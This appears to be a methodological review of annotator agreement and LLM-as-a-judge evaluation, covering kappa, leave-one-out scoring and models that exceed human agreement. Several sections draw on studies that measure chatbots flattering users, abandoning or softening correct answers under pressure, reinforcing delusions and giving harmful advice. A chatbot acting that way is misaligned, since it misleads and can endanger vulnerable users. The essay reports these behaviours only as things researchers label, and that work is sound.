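| LLM judge and one annotator, kappa | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Two annotators, kappa | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LLM judge and the annotators' shared label, percent agreement | 44.9% | 85.2% |

Merging categories can't lower percent agreement, because labels that matched before still match. It can lower kappa, because it also raises chance agreement. The higher kappas therefore show that much of the disagreement was about how far the chatbot had revised its claim, and less of it was about whether the chatbot had kept the claim.

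The last row includes only responses on which both annotators agreed, so their disagreement can't explain the 44.9%. The judge may have drawn the line between a maintained claim and a modified one differently from both annotators, and merging the categories hides that difference without correcting it.

Merging "maintained" and "modified" into one category also loses information. The judge classed 65.0% of all responses as maintaining the original claim and 18.4% as modifying it. With the two merged, a chatbot that softens a correct answer under pressure is counted the same as one that repeats it unchanged. That would be a serious loss in a study of sycophancy, though it might not matter to someone who only wants to know how often chatbots abandon their answers.

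### Higher agreement on a narrower question

Any of these remedies can raise agreement by changing what the labels measure. Nakamura and colleagues give the extreme example of counting a keyword, which anyone can repeat exactly but which rarely captures the intended concept. Labelling every unclear text "no" has the same problem. In the study of unstated premises, alpha rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three training rounds, and rose most after the researchers limited the task to controversial content. That limit suited a study of controversial politics, but the higher alpha doesn't show that annotators got better at finding unstated premises in general.

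Li and colleagues consider a similar objection to their definition of sycophancy. Some researchers want to count excessive praise and validation as sycophantic even when nobody has shown that they made a reply less sound. These researchers argue that a strict definition adopted too early could exclude behaviour worth studying. Li and colleagues reply that a concept with no clear boundary eventually explains very little, and that researchers who share a rule can still study different kinds of behaviour. Their split codebook makes this reply more convincing, because researchers who prefer the broader concept can ignore the third condition. By design, 14 of the pilot's items clearly met all three conditions and another ten met only the first two, so the broader definition would count all 24.

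Researchers can also check whether a revised codebook still measures the original concept. If the new rules for the Cold War passages had led the annotators to agree on something narrower, their labels should have matched each other more often than they matched those from the original study. Nakamura and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rates. This is reassuring, but the revised codebook included examples from the original study, which may have steered annotators towards that study's labels.

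For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of forcing a label. Suppose 30 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 50 clearly negative, and 20 could reasonably be either. The share of positive texts is then between 30% and 50%. A rule that labelled every ambiguous text negative would give exactly 30%, and the annotators might agree perfectly, but that precision would come entirely from the rule. If many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

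Sometimes the intended target is the writer's own judgement rather than the readers'. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which emotions each of their own posts expressed. Six other people then labelled each post using the same list of emotions, taken from GoEmotions. The kappa between the readers' majority label and the writer's own label ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. Five language models generally agreed with each other more than the human readers did, but the kappas between their majority labels and the writers' labels fell within the same range.

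A codebook that made readers agree more often would raise the limit on how well a model can predict the emotions readers perceive, but it wouldn't necessarily bring their labels closer to the author's. A model could match the readers' consensus perfectly and still be wrong about what the author was expressing. The authors' labels aren't perfect either, since each author labelled a post only once and might have chosen different emotions on another day.

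## Evidence that model agreement follows human agreement

Models tend to agree less with people where people agree less with each other. Researchers have found this pattern when comparing whole tasks, single texts within a task, and different labels for the same texts. Some of it would appear even if a model did equally well everywhere, because human agreement and model agreement are both calculated from the same human labels.

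### Fourteen political science tasks

The codebook revision by Nakamura and colleagues was part of a larger study. They took one yes-or-no label from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study at random. The three authors and 13 models then labelled all the texts using the same codebooks. The authors did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked.

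Agreement among the three varied widely. They almost always agreed on whether a candidate's message attacked an opponent (98.7% agreement, alpha 0.87), but their agreement on emotive rhetoric in parliament was no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks into two groups of seven at an alpha of 0.4.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human alpha, average | 0.61 | 0.28 |
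| Model–human alpha, all models but the oldest | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Human–human percent agreement, average | 87% | 75% |

The models' score ranges for the two groups of tasks don't overlap, so the best model on the less reliable tasks scored below the second-worst on the more reliable ones. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the choice of model affected scores less than the group a task belonged to.

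The grouping of tasks by reliability partly reflects how rare the positive labels are. Annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a diplomat was discussing commercial issues, but few texts qualified and alpha was only 0.37, so the task counts as less reliable. They agreed just 72% of the time on gun control, but alpha was 0.41, which put that task in the more reliable group. In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, which makes alpha unstable.

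An older study of software engineering shows the same trend with a large exception. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) gave models ten tasks that people had already done, such as rating how accurately a sentence summarises a piece of code. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between human–human and model–human alpha is 0.49, calculated from the published averages for the three best models of the time. It rises to 0.87 without the task of deciding whether a code change had resolved an automatic warning. On that task, people had an alpha of 0.80 with each other, but models had an alpha of only 0.15 with people.

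### Texts that divide people

Tasks differ in more than how much people disagree about them, so comparing texts within a task is a better test. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of three annotators and checked whether the other two agreed about each text. They then measured how often each model matched the annotator set aside, and repeated this for all three annotators. In the more reliable tasks, the average model matched that annotator on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

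The held-out annotator matters because sorting and scoring texts with the same labels can create a trend where none exists. In the dataset described earlier, every item splits people 80/20. If five people label each item, the best possible model matches the winning label on 99.9% of the items where all five agree, 98.5% of those that split four to one, and 80% of those that split three to two. The items are all equally hard, but the answer that fewer people would give is more likely to have won a close vote by luck. Scored against a sixth person's labels, the same model would match 80% in every group.

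In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five annotators compared each chatbot turn with one written by a professional scriptwriter, rating among other things how similar the content was. Their average kappa was 0.33. An LLM judge's agreement with the winning rating was 0.34 when only two of the five had chosen it, 0.38 when three or four had, and 0.63 when all five had. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. They may be right, but the judge's agreement would rise in this way even if every item were equally difficult.

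In the 14 political science tasks, models still scored lower on contested texts when they were scored against an annotator who had no part in sorting the texts, so some texts do divide people more than others. If annotators had been evenly split between two answers on every contested text, no model could expect to match more than half the labels. The models matched about 66%, so one answer was usually more popular than the other.

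With three annotators and two labels, setting one annotator aside leaves two who disagree only if the panel split two to one and the annotator set aside was in the majority. The 66% is therefore how often models sided with the majority of a split panel. Combined with the published counts of unanimous and split texts, it shows roughly how well the average model did on each kind.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
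|---|---|---|
| Texts that split the three annotators | 19% | 37% |
| Model matches the label, unanimous texts | about 93% | about 90% |
| Model sides with the majority, split texts | about 66% | about 65% |
| Model matches a single annotator, all texts | about 86% | about 77% |

Models' overall agreement with the annotators was about nine points lower in the less reliable group of tasks, mainly because that group had nearly twice as many split texts. On a split text, any label contradicts at least one of the three annotators, so a model that always chose the majority label would still have lost six of those nine points. When split and unanimous texts are considered separately, models did almost equally well in both groups of tasks.

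Unlike these figures, the models' agreement with each other doesn't depend on any human label, so it can show whether the split texts were harder for the models themselves. In the more reliable tasks, two models picked at random gave different labels to about 8% of the unanimous texts and 27% of the split ones. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 9% and 26%.

Some models also labeled texts less consistently when human annotators disagreed about them. Nakamura and colleagues had seven models label each text ten times, with some randomness in the output. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave more than one label to 41% of the texts that annotators disagreed on and 11% of the texts that they labeled unanimously. Two other models showed a clear difference in the same direction, and the remaining four did not.

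The three annotators were the paper's authors, so other people might not disagree on the same texts. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues took 20 texts from each of two studies, the 10 on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least, and asked five specialists to label them, two for one study and three for the other. The specialists' agreement fell from 93% on the texts with the most model agreement to 60% on those with the least. The sample is small and leaves out texts between the extremes. But the researchers selected the texts by model agreement and new people labelled them, so a shared set of human labels can't have produced the drop.

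Agreement among crowd workers who labelled the same 40 texts did not drop in this way. It was low even on the texts the models agreed on, and slightly higher (66%) on the others. Across all 14 tasks, the crowd workers did disagree more about the texts the models disagreed on, but their agreement with the three authors was low in both groups of tasks. If annotators pay too little attention, their disagreement is weak evidence of which texts are difficult.

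Two further studies had labels from the original researchers' own annotators. In one, on nostalgia in political texts, two models were nearly twice as likely to disagree on a text if the annotators had also disagreed on it. In the other, the difference was smaller, and its 95% confidence interval just included zero.

### Eight chatbot behaviours

Comparing several labels on the same texts keeps the annotators and material fixed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each between ChatGPT and a model playing the user. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every turn for eight behaviours, rating each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The first three columns of numbers show kappa for whether a behaviour was present. The last shows its average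 intensity per turn, which counts repeated instances and weights them by strength.

| Behaviour | Two people | GPT-5 and first grader | GPT-5 and second grader | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to help | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.06 |
| Escalation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| De-escalation | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
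| Pushback | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.30 |
| Harmful advice | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Across the eight behaviours, human annotators' kappa with each other correlates at about 0.93 with GPT-5's average kappa with them. Help referral lies far from the other behaviours, and without it the correlation falls to 0.84. With only seven behaviours left, the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 would run from about 0.24 to 0.98, even if the behaviours were independent of each other.

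The behaviours' definitions overlap, so the behaviours aren't independent. When the two research assistants disagreed about escalation or harmful advice, one of them had often marked the same passage as reinforcing a delusion. GPT-5 had to apply the same definitions, so the overlap could have lowered its agreement with people too. Kirgis and colleagues think more training and fewer, more distinct behaviours would have raised agreement.

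Rarity may contribute to the low kappa for harmful advice, but it can't easily explain the low kappa for sycophancy. Sycophancy had the second-highest average intensity of the eight, well above help referral, yet its kappa was about a quarter of help referral's. A more likely reason is that people easily recognise a suggestion to call a crisis line but disagree about when warmth becomes flattery.

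People sometimes agree more than this about chatbot behaviour. In *EUDAIMONIA*, annotators checked each reply against one specific rule, and the human–human and model–human kappas were both close to those for help referral.

In *SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised replies, three people rated 30 replies for fluency, concreteness and coverage. They agreed least about coverage, with an alpha of 0.65 compared with 0.79 for fluency. Two LLM judges' scores also correlated least with the average human rating on coverage.

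### Choosing the better of two answers

Many chatbot evaluations ask people which of two answers they prefer. Large collections of these preferences should be the best place to test whether human agreement predicts model agreement, but few keep several people's votes on the same pair of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had to drop two well-known collections because one had a single participant per conversation and the other had published only combined scores.

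A single human vote per comparison isn't enough to judge how well a model matches human preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) covers 27,734 comparisons, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer. Three models agreed with the human preference about 70% of the time and with each other about 80%. The 70% is a very good score if a second person would have repeated the first one's choice 60% of the time, but a poor one if they would have repeated it 90% of the time.

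Jha reanalysed MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. Three LLM judges matched the experts' majority label on 43% to 47% of comparisons and the crowd's on 47% to 54%, counting only comparisons where the judge chose the same answer in both presentation orders. These low scores fit the claim that low human agreement predicts low model agreement. But two experts who disagree have no majority, so about half of the expert labels came from a tie-breaking rule, and no judge could have predicted those from the answers alone.

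All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where both crowd workers agreed with each other and both experts did too, the crowd's label differed from the experts' 23.6% of the time. High agreement within one group therefore doesn't guarantee a high limit on how well a model can match another group's labels.

Three smaller studies from 2026 had several people judge the same pairs and report a kappa.

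| What people compared | Human–human kappa | Model's kappa | Reference for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues about everyday tasks | 0.19 | 0.34 | Single annotators |
| Replies by a dementia caregiver | 0.52 | 0.64 | Majority of three |
| Answers about health checkups | 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.78 | Single annotators |

The dialogues come from *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), the caregiver replies from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), and the health answers from *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026). The best model in each study did better where people agreed more. But the worst model judging health answers scored about as low as the models judging dialogues, even though the two people comparing health answers seldom disagreed, so high human agreement makes a good score possible without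 guaranteeing it. The models' task in the health study also differed slightly from the people's, since the models mostly scored each answer separately while the people compared answers in pairs.

Ties account for much of the disagreement in preference data. In the study of dialogues, two people gave the same verdict on 47.4% of pairs when "tie" was an option, and the judges matched people on 59.0%. With ties excluded, the figures rose to 65.1% and 76.3%. When two people agree on 65.1% of pairs and there are only two labels, the highest possible rate of matching one annotator is between 65.1% and 77.5%. The judges were therefore close to the highest score that human disagreement could allow, although the human and judge figures come from slightly different sets of pairs.

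*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows that how closely models seem to follow human agreement can depend on how ties are counted. When two people compared research ideas, they gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time. They preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of cases, and in the rest one of them declared a tie. Two LLM judges gave exactly the same verdict as people on about 64% and 65% of comparisons, far above the rate between people. If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, the judges agreed with people in 90% and 93% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

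The evidence about preferences within a single study is weaker. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed with each other only 56% of the time. The LLM judge was more accurate on pairs where people agreed more, with a correlation of 0.30, mostly because of pairs in which one argument was much better than the other. But the study used the same votes to measure both human agreement and the judge's accuracy, so some of this correlation would appear even if every pair were equally hard.

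*JudgeProfile* (2026) compared agreement on overall preferences with agreement on specific attributes of the replies. Seven people rated 23 selected pairs of replies, and they agreed 62.1% of the time on which reply was better overall and 92.3% of the time on the attributes. When the researchers kept only the stable answers from 19 LLM judges, all 171 pairs of judges also agreed less on overall preferences than on attributes. When each judge read the items only once, the gap disappeared, with 76.7% agreement on overall preferences and 76.5% on attributes. It is therefore unclear whether the models share people's difficulty with the overall question.

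Annotators disagree partly because "better" leaves them to choose their own standard. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in earlier preference data and found that most came from causes such as underspecified requests or differences over style. If one person wants a short answer and another a thorough one, a model that isn't told whose label it is predicting can only predict what most people would want.

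### Noisy labels in both figures

Human–human and model–human agreement are almost bound to correlate, because both are calculated from the same noisy labels. Suppose three annotators and a model all have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, but on one task an annotator labels at random. The average kappa between people falls to 0.2, because that annotator belongs to two of the three human pairs, and the model's average kappa with people falls to 0.4. The task now looks subjective and hard for the model, although neither the texts nor the model has changed.

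For graded ratings, the limit on a model's correlation with the labels is the square root of the correlation between annotators. A model that tracked the annotators' shared judgement equally well for every behaviour would reach the same fraction of this limit each time, but its raw agreement would be lower for behaviours on which people agreed less. Kirgis and colleagues also report the correlations between graders' intensity scores, so this pattern can be checked.

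| Behaviour | Two people | GPT-5 with one person, average | Limit | GPT-5 as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to help | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Escalation | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| De-escalation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Pushback | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
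| Redirection to a safer topic | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| Harmful advice | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The first two columns have a correlation of 0.95, even higher than that of the kappas. The last column has no such trend. By this estimate, GPT-5 tracked the graders' shared judgement as well on sycophancy as on help referral. Its raw agreement was much lower on sycophancy because the graders agreed so little with each other about it.

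These estimates are rough, as the value above 1 for redirection shows. That value comes from dividing by the square root of a very small correlation. The estimates would also be too high for any behaviour on which GPT-5 shared a grader's errors, such as mistaking length for flattery. Even so, these data don't support the conclusion that GPT-5 is bad at recognising sycophancy, which a researcher might draw from the 0.93 correlation alone.

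### Designs that separate the explanations

Researchers can remove the effect of shared labels by measuring human–human agreement with some annotators and model–human agreement with others, much as Inoshita did for emotion labels. Comparing tasks this way requires at least three annotators, two to measure human agreement and a third to score the model, so Kirgis and colleagues could not have done it with only two graders per conversation. The correlation across tasks must be calculated separately for each choice of third annotator, because averaging over the choices within each task first would include every annotator in both measures again.

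Rare labels need a different remedy, because they lower kappa for both people and models, whoever does the scoring. Researchers can compare labels that are about equally common, or report how often a second annotator or a model applies a label when the first annotator did. The text-level comparison by Nakamura and colleagues avoids the problem because it uses plain matching rates. Their finding that specialists disagreed more about the texts the models disagreed on also avoids it, so it is some of the best evidence that certain texts are hard for both people and models.

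The evidence for shared difficulty is weaker when whole tasks are compared. In the ten software tasks, Ahmed and colleagues found that models agreed more with people on tasks where the models agreed more with each other. But the models' agreement with each other had little relation to people's agreement with each other. The published averages imply a correlation of about −0.2 over all ten tasks and 0.26 without the task about warnings. On whether a code summary was concise, the models had an alpha of 0.74 with each other, while people had 0.24, so models can share a standard that people don't.

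The fact that models and annotators find the same texts hard doesn't show that human disagreement limits the models. A long or technical text can be hard for both a model and hurried annotators, even if careful readers would all give the same answer. One way to check is to compare the model with the annotators' majority label. If annotators vary around a shared answer that the model has found, the model should agree more with the majority label than with single annotators. Nakamura and colleagues found that using the majority label of their three annotators raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average, so some of the disagreement was individual variation of this kind.

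Three annotators per text are too few to show how much more the models could improve. In the more reliable tasks, the average model matched individual annotators on about 86% of texts, while labels that always followed the majority would have matched them on about 94%. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were about 77% and 88%. But a two-to-one vote often happens by chance, so no model could be expected to predict all of those votes.

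Only collecting many more labels for the split texts can explain the remaining gap. Suppose 50 new people labelled each text. If the most popular answer received 66% of the votes on average, no model could do better than the 66% these models already reach. If it received 85%, the models would be missing answers that most people give. The earlier study of sentence pairs suggests that many of the original majorities would change, since 100 new labels per pair overturned between a quarter and a third of the three-to-two votes.

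## When a model agrees with people more than people agree with each other

On six of the eight chatbot behaviours in the study of delusional conversations, GPT-5 agreed with the two graders more than they agreed with each other. Results like this are common and don't require a model to understand the question better than people do. Two people labelling the same item can disagree because either of them makes a mistake or takes an unusual view. A model that always gives the typical answer disagrees with a person only when that person gives a different one.

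### One source of noise instead of two

Suppose a question has two possible labels and every item has a true answer. A person gives the true answer with probability $q$ and a model with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent. They match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

For two people, the model's accuracy $r$ becomes another $q$, and the probability is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The model's lead is the difference between the two:

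$$(r-q)(2q-1)$$

If human annotators do better than chance and a model is more accurate than they are, the model agrees with them more than they agree with each other.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses this reasoning to explain its own results. Research assistants read 160 conversations in which a chatbot advised someone on a decision, and marked which of a list of considerations the chatbot had raised, such as that a task might be boring. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same questions. It matched the assistants 79.0% of the time, and they matched each other 72.9% of the time. The paper points out that accuracies of 0.93 for the model and 0.84 for a person would produce this gap:

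$$0.93 \times 0.84 + 0.07 \times 0.16 \approx 0.79$$

$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

The results differ from the published percentages by about 0.2 points because the paper rounds the accuracies.

These accuracies are one possible explanation, not a measurement, because nobody knew the true answers and a formula with two unknown accuracies can fit almost any pair of agreement rates. The formula also assumes that every consideration is equally easy to spot. On that assumption, a perfect model would match the assistants about 84% of the time, which is the highest limit that 72.9% agreement allows. If some considerations were obvious and others debatable, the limit would be lower and Claude would be closer to it.

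A similar rule applies to graded ratings. If a model's errors are unrelated to people's, it agrees with people more than they agree with each other once its correlation with the shared value is higher than one person's, which is $\sqrt{\rho_1}$. This threshold is lower when people agree less.

A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other on one question may not do so on another. In the same study, the assistants also rated how flattering the chatbot was and how much it agreed with the user, both on a scale from 1 to 9. For flattery, Claude's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.45, compared with 0.22 between two assistants. For agreement with the user, Claude's correlation with the assistants was 0.30, compared with 0.42 between two assistants. The second difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the paper's remark that Claude's correlations were "if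 anything higher".

### Different thresholds and missing information

In the basic simulation by Richie and colleagues, the model's kappa was 0.35 and the annotators' was 0.16. Both annotators followed the same rule and differed only by chance, so they could equally be one person who labelled every test item twice. A model can therefore also agree with someone more than that person agrees with their own earlier labels.

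Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistently each applied their own rule, and withheld some of the relevant information from the model. They also tested models that chose their answers partly at random. The model came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations, measured by F1, a score that combines the share of positive labels a model finds with the share of its own positive labels that are correct. Some of these leads are probably due to chance, because a model that follows the annotators' rule and is as random as they are is equivalent to another annotator and should only tie with them.

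The model's lead widened when annotators used different thresholds. A model trained on labels from a strict annotator and a lenient one learns a threshold somewhere in between. The annotators disagree about the items that fall between their two thresholds, and the model's labels match each annotator's on about half of those items. The model can therefore agree with each annotator more than they agree with each other, even if both are perfectly consistent.

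Missing information has the opposite effect. In the simulation, annotators based their labels on two cues, but the model saw only one. The table shows what this setup implies for annotators who never contradict themselves and give the second cue half the weight of the first. The gap between their thresholds is measured in standard deviations of the first cue.

| Gap between thresholds | Human–human agreement | Model–human agreement, both cues | Model–human agreement, second cue missing |
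|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 83% | 80% |

With both cues, the model reaches the limit for two fixed annotators, which is halfway between their agreement and 100%. Annotators who share a threshold always agree with each other, but a model without the second cue agrees with them much less often because it lacks part of the information they use. When their thresholds are half a standard deviation apart, the model agrees with them slightly more often than they agree with each other, even though it still lacks the second cue.

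The simulated model agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other in eight combinations. In all eight it lacked the second cue, and in seven it also answered partly at random. In one of the other combinations, which Richie and colleagues consider realistic, the annotators had a respectable kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a little information. The model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

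### Twenty earlier systems

Long before LLM judges, real systems matched human labels more closely than annotators matched each other's. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 of these systems in six papers, on tasks such as recognising medical terms in clinical notes, finding heart attacks in health records and spotting stress errors in German spoken by French learners. Their median score was 0.84, while the median agreement between annotators was 0.75.

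Most of these comparisons set a system's F1 against an agreement score, which can be a different measure. One of the more convincing cases is a 2015 competition to extract events and times from clinical notes. An adjudicator had settled the final labels, so the organisers could score both the annotators and the competing systems against them. A few systems scored higher than the annotators, even though the adjudicator had probably seen the annotators' labels.

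Boguslav and Cohen also argued that the 20 results weren't just noise, because the systems' scores rose with human agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and noise would have shown no such pattern. But they had selected systems that scored higher than the agreement figure, and this selection creates a correlation by itself. If you draw pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep only those in which the first is larger, the numbers in the remaining pairs correlate at 0.5. Boguslav and Cohen also searched specifically for such systems, so their results can't show how common these systems were, but the strong claim fails despite both problems.

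### Scoring the model against a panel and people against each other

Many recent reports of models beating human agreement compare the model with a panel's consensus but compare people with each other, which favours the model. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people and models rated figures from computer science papers on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and how well the caption fits. On 1,200 figures, the best model came within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time, while two raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time.

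The model's 93.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because most figures scored about 8. Someone who gave every figure the overall average of 8.13 would have come within one point 87.9% of the time. Deng and colleagues report this baseline and warn against treating the results as superhuman.

Comparing a model and annotators against different references can hide which has the higher agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports 81.5% for GPT-4o and 75.2% for the annotators. If each of the three annotators chose between two labels for every reply, the 75.2% implies that all three agreed on about 63% of replies. GPT-4o's agreement with single annotators could then be anywhere from 69% to 81%, depending on how many of its errors fell on those replies. It was probably above 75.2%, since models tend to do better on items where annotators are unanimous.

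In two studies from 2026, a model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but the two results are very different. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studies image generators that write a text before drawing. Four annotators and an AI judge rated how well 168 images matched a description, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average weighted kappa between two annotators was 0.53. The judge's kappa with the annotators' majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two annotators. But its kappa with each individual annotator was only 0.53 to 0.58, so nearly all of its apparent lead came from comparing it with the majority label instead of with individual annotators.

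In the other study, *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers gave each of ten AI-written business decisions four ratings, on criteria such as how well the decision was justified. The rank correlation between two managers' ratings averaged 0.158, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average. The paper concludes that Claude follows the consensus more consistently than any single expert follows another, but the best-matched pair of managers correlated at 0.88.

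Claude's 0.715 looks impossibly high next to 0.158, but it is within the limit for a panel this large. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the 16 managers' average is

$$\rho_{16} = \frac{16 \times 0.158}{1 + 15 \times 0.158} \approx 0.75$$

The limit is the square root of this, about 0.87. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how well another manager would have matched the average. The next table compares the two studies. Values marked "about" are estimates, and the first two figures for the images are weighted kappas instead of correlations.

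| | Two people | Judge and one person | Another person and the panel's average | Judge and the panel's average | Limit for the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four image annotators | 0.53 | 0.56 | about 0.66 | 0.70 | about 0.91 |
| Sixteen managers | 0.16 | about 0.33 | about 0.34 | 0.715 | about 0.87 |

The image judge was about 5% ahead of a person, whichever reference was used. Claude's agreement with the managers was about twice what another manager's would have been, so Claude would still lead in a fair comparison. The estimate for Claude is uncertain, because the 40 ratings cover only ten decisions and the formula is approximate for rank correlations.

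### Fair comparisons

The simplest fair design measures the model's agreement with each annotator separately and compares the average with human–human agreement, as *EUDAIMONIA* does. Researchers who prefer a panel as the reference can use leave-one-out scoring, which means removing one annotator, scoring both that annotator and the model against the rest, and repeating this for every annotator.

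Researchers often apply leave-one-out scoring only to the people. Xu and colleagues compared each image annotator with the average of the other three, which gave correlations of 0.59 to 0.66, but compared the judge with the average of all four. An average of four annotators is slightly more reliable than an average of three, which raises the judge's correlation by an estimated 3%. If the judge were also compared with three annotators, its correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.68, still just above the best annotator's 0.66.

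The choice of measure also matters. In *SciFigQual-Bench*, individual raters differed from the average of the other raters by 0.70 points. The best model differed from the full average by 0.42 points, and the constant guess of 8.13 differed from it by 0.57. The constant guess therefore also beats individual raters, even though it contains no information about any figure. This happens because it has no noise, and the real differences between figures are small compared with the noise in a person's ratings. The constant guess would not score well on kappa or a correlation, because always giving the same answer earns no credit on either. The best model did learn something, since its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the raters' average.

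Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned leave-one-out scoring into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It asks whether an LLM could stand in for a member of the panel, and needs at least three annotators:

1. Remove one annotator. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the LLM, and how many chose the same label as the removed annotator.
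2. Whichever has more matches wins the item. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Compare the two win rates. The LLM passes against this annotator if its win rate is significantly higher than the annotator's minus a margin, $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. If the LLM passes against at least half of them, the test supports using it in place of a person.

The margin accounts for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. With a margin of 0.2, an LLM that wins on 80% of items can pass against an expert who wins on 90%, if there are enough items. Passing means the LLM is good enough to be worth using for the savings, though it may still be worse than the person it replaces.

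With three annotators and two labels, the test is also lenient on items where annotators disagree. When the panel splits two to one, the LLM beats the dissenter if it chooses the majority label and does not lose to any annotator if it chooses the minority label. It can lose only on items where all three annotators agree. An LLM that chooses the minority label on every split item could therefore still pass, so researchers who care about those items should examine them separately or use a larger panel.

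### Why a lead does not show superhuman judgement

Beating human–human agreement means doing better than one noisy person, and a few people voting can often do that too. If the research assistants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* really were right 84% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority vote of three of them would be right with probability

$$0.84^3 + 3 \times 0.84^2 \times 0.16 \approx 0.93$$

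The paper's calculation gives the same accuracy for Claude. The Spearman–Brown formula allows a similar comparison for ratings. The image judge tracked the annotators' shared rating about as well as the average of 1.3 annotators would, and Claude tracked the managers' shared rating about as well as the average of 11 managers would. A model that could replace 11 managers would be very useful, but it would still be predicting what managers think on average.

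A model can also score higher on agreement by sharing people's mistakes. On a ten-question yes-or-no test, 80% of people might answer each of the first nine questions correctly, but 80% might get the tenth wrong because of a common misconception. A model that always gives the most popular answer would match people's answers 80% of the time, while a specialist who is always right would match them only 74% of the time.

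To show that a model judges better than people, researchers need answers that don't depend on the annotators' opinions. One of the six papers that Boguslav and Cohen found comes close to having them. It tested whether people and a program could detect lies in recordings from real trials, and used the trials' outcomes to decide who had lied. Those outcomes can be wrong, but they don't depend on what the annotators thought of the recordings. People did only slightly better than chance, and the program did much better. For questions such as how flattering a reply is, there may be no such answer to check against, so it isn't clear what superhuman judgement would mean.

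High agreement can also hide a bias. The managers gave the business decisions an average of 4.58 out of 5, while Claude gave them 3.53. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, which would matter a lot to anyone using a fixed pass mark, though not to someone who only wanted to rank the decisions.

The image judge had a bias that was harder to find. Xu and colleagues tested whether images improved when the generator received a short, correct description instead of its own longer reasoning. On 40 new prompts, the judge scored the images made from the short description 0.38 points higher on a 0-to-2 scale. Two annotators rated the same images and put the difference at 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. A second AI judge had also favoured the short description, by about 0.23 points across the full set of images. Both judges are Qwen models and so may share the same bias, although the paper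 describes the second as coming from a different family.

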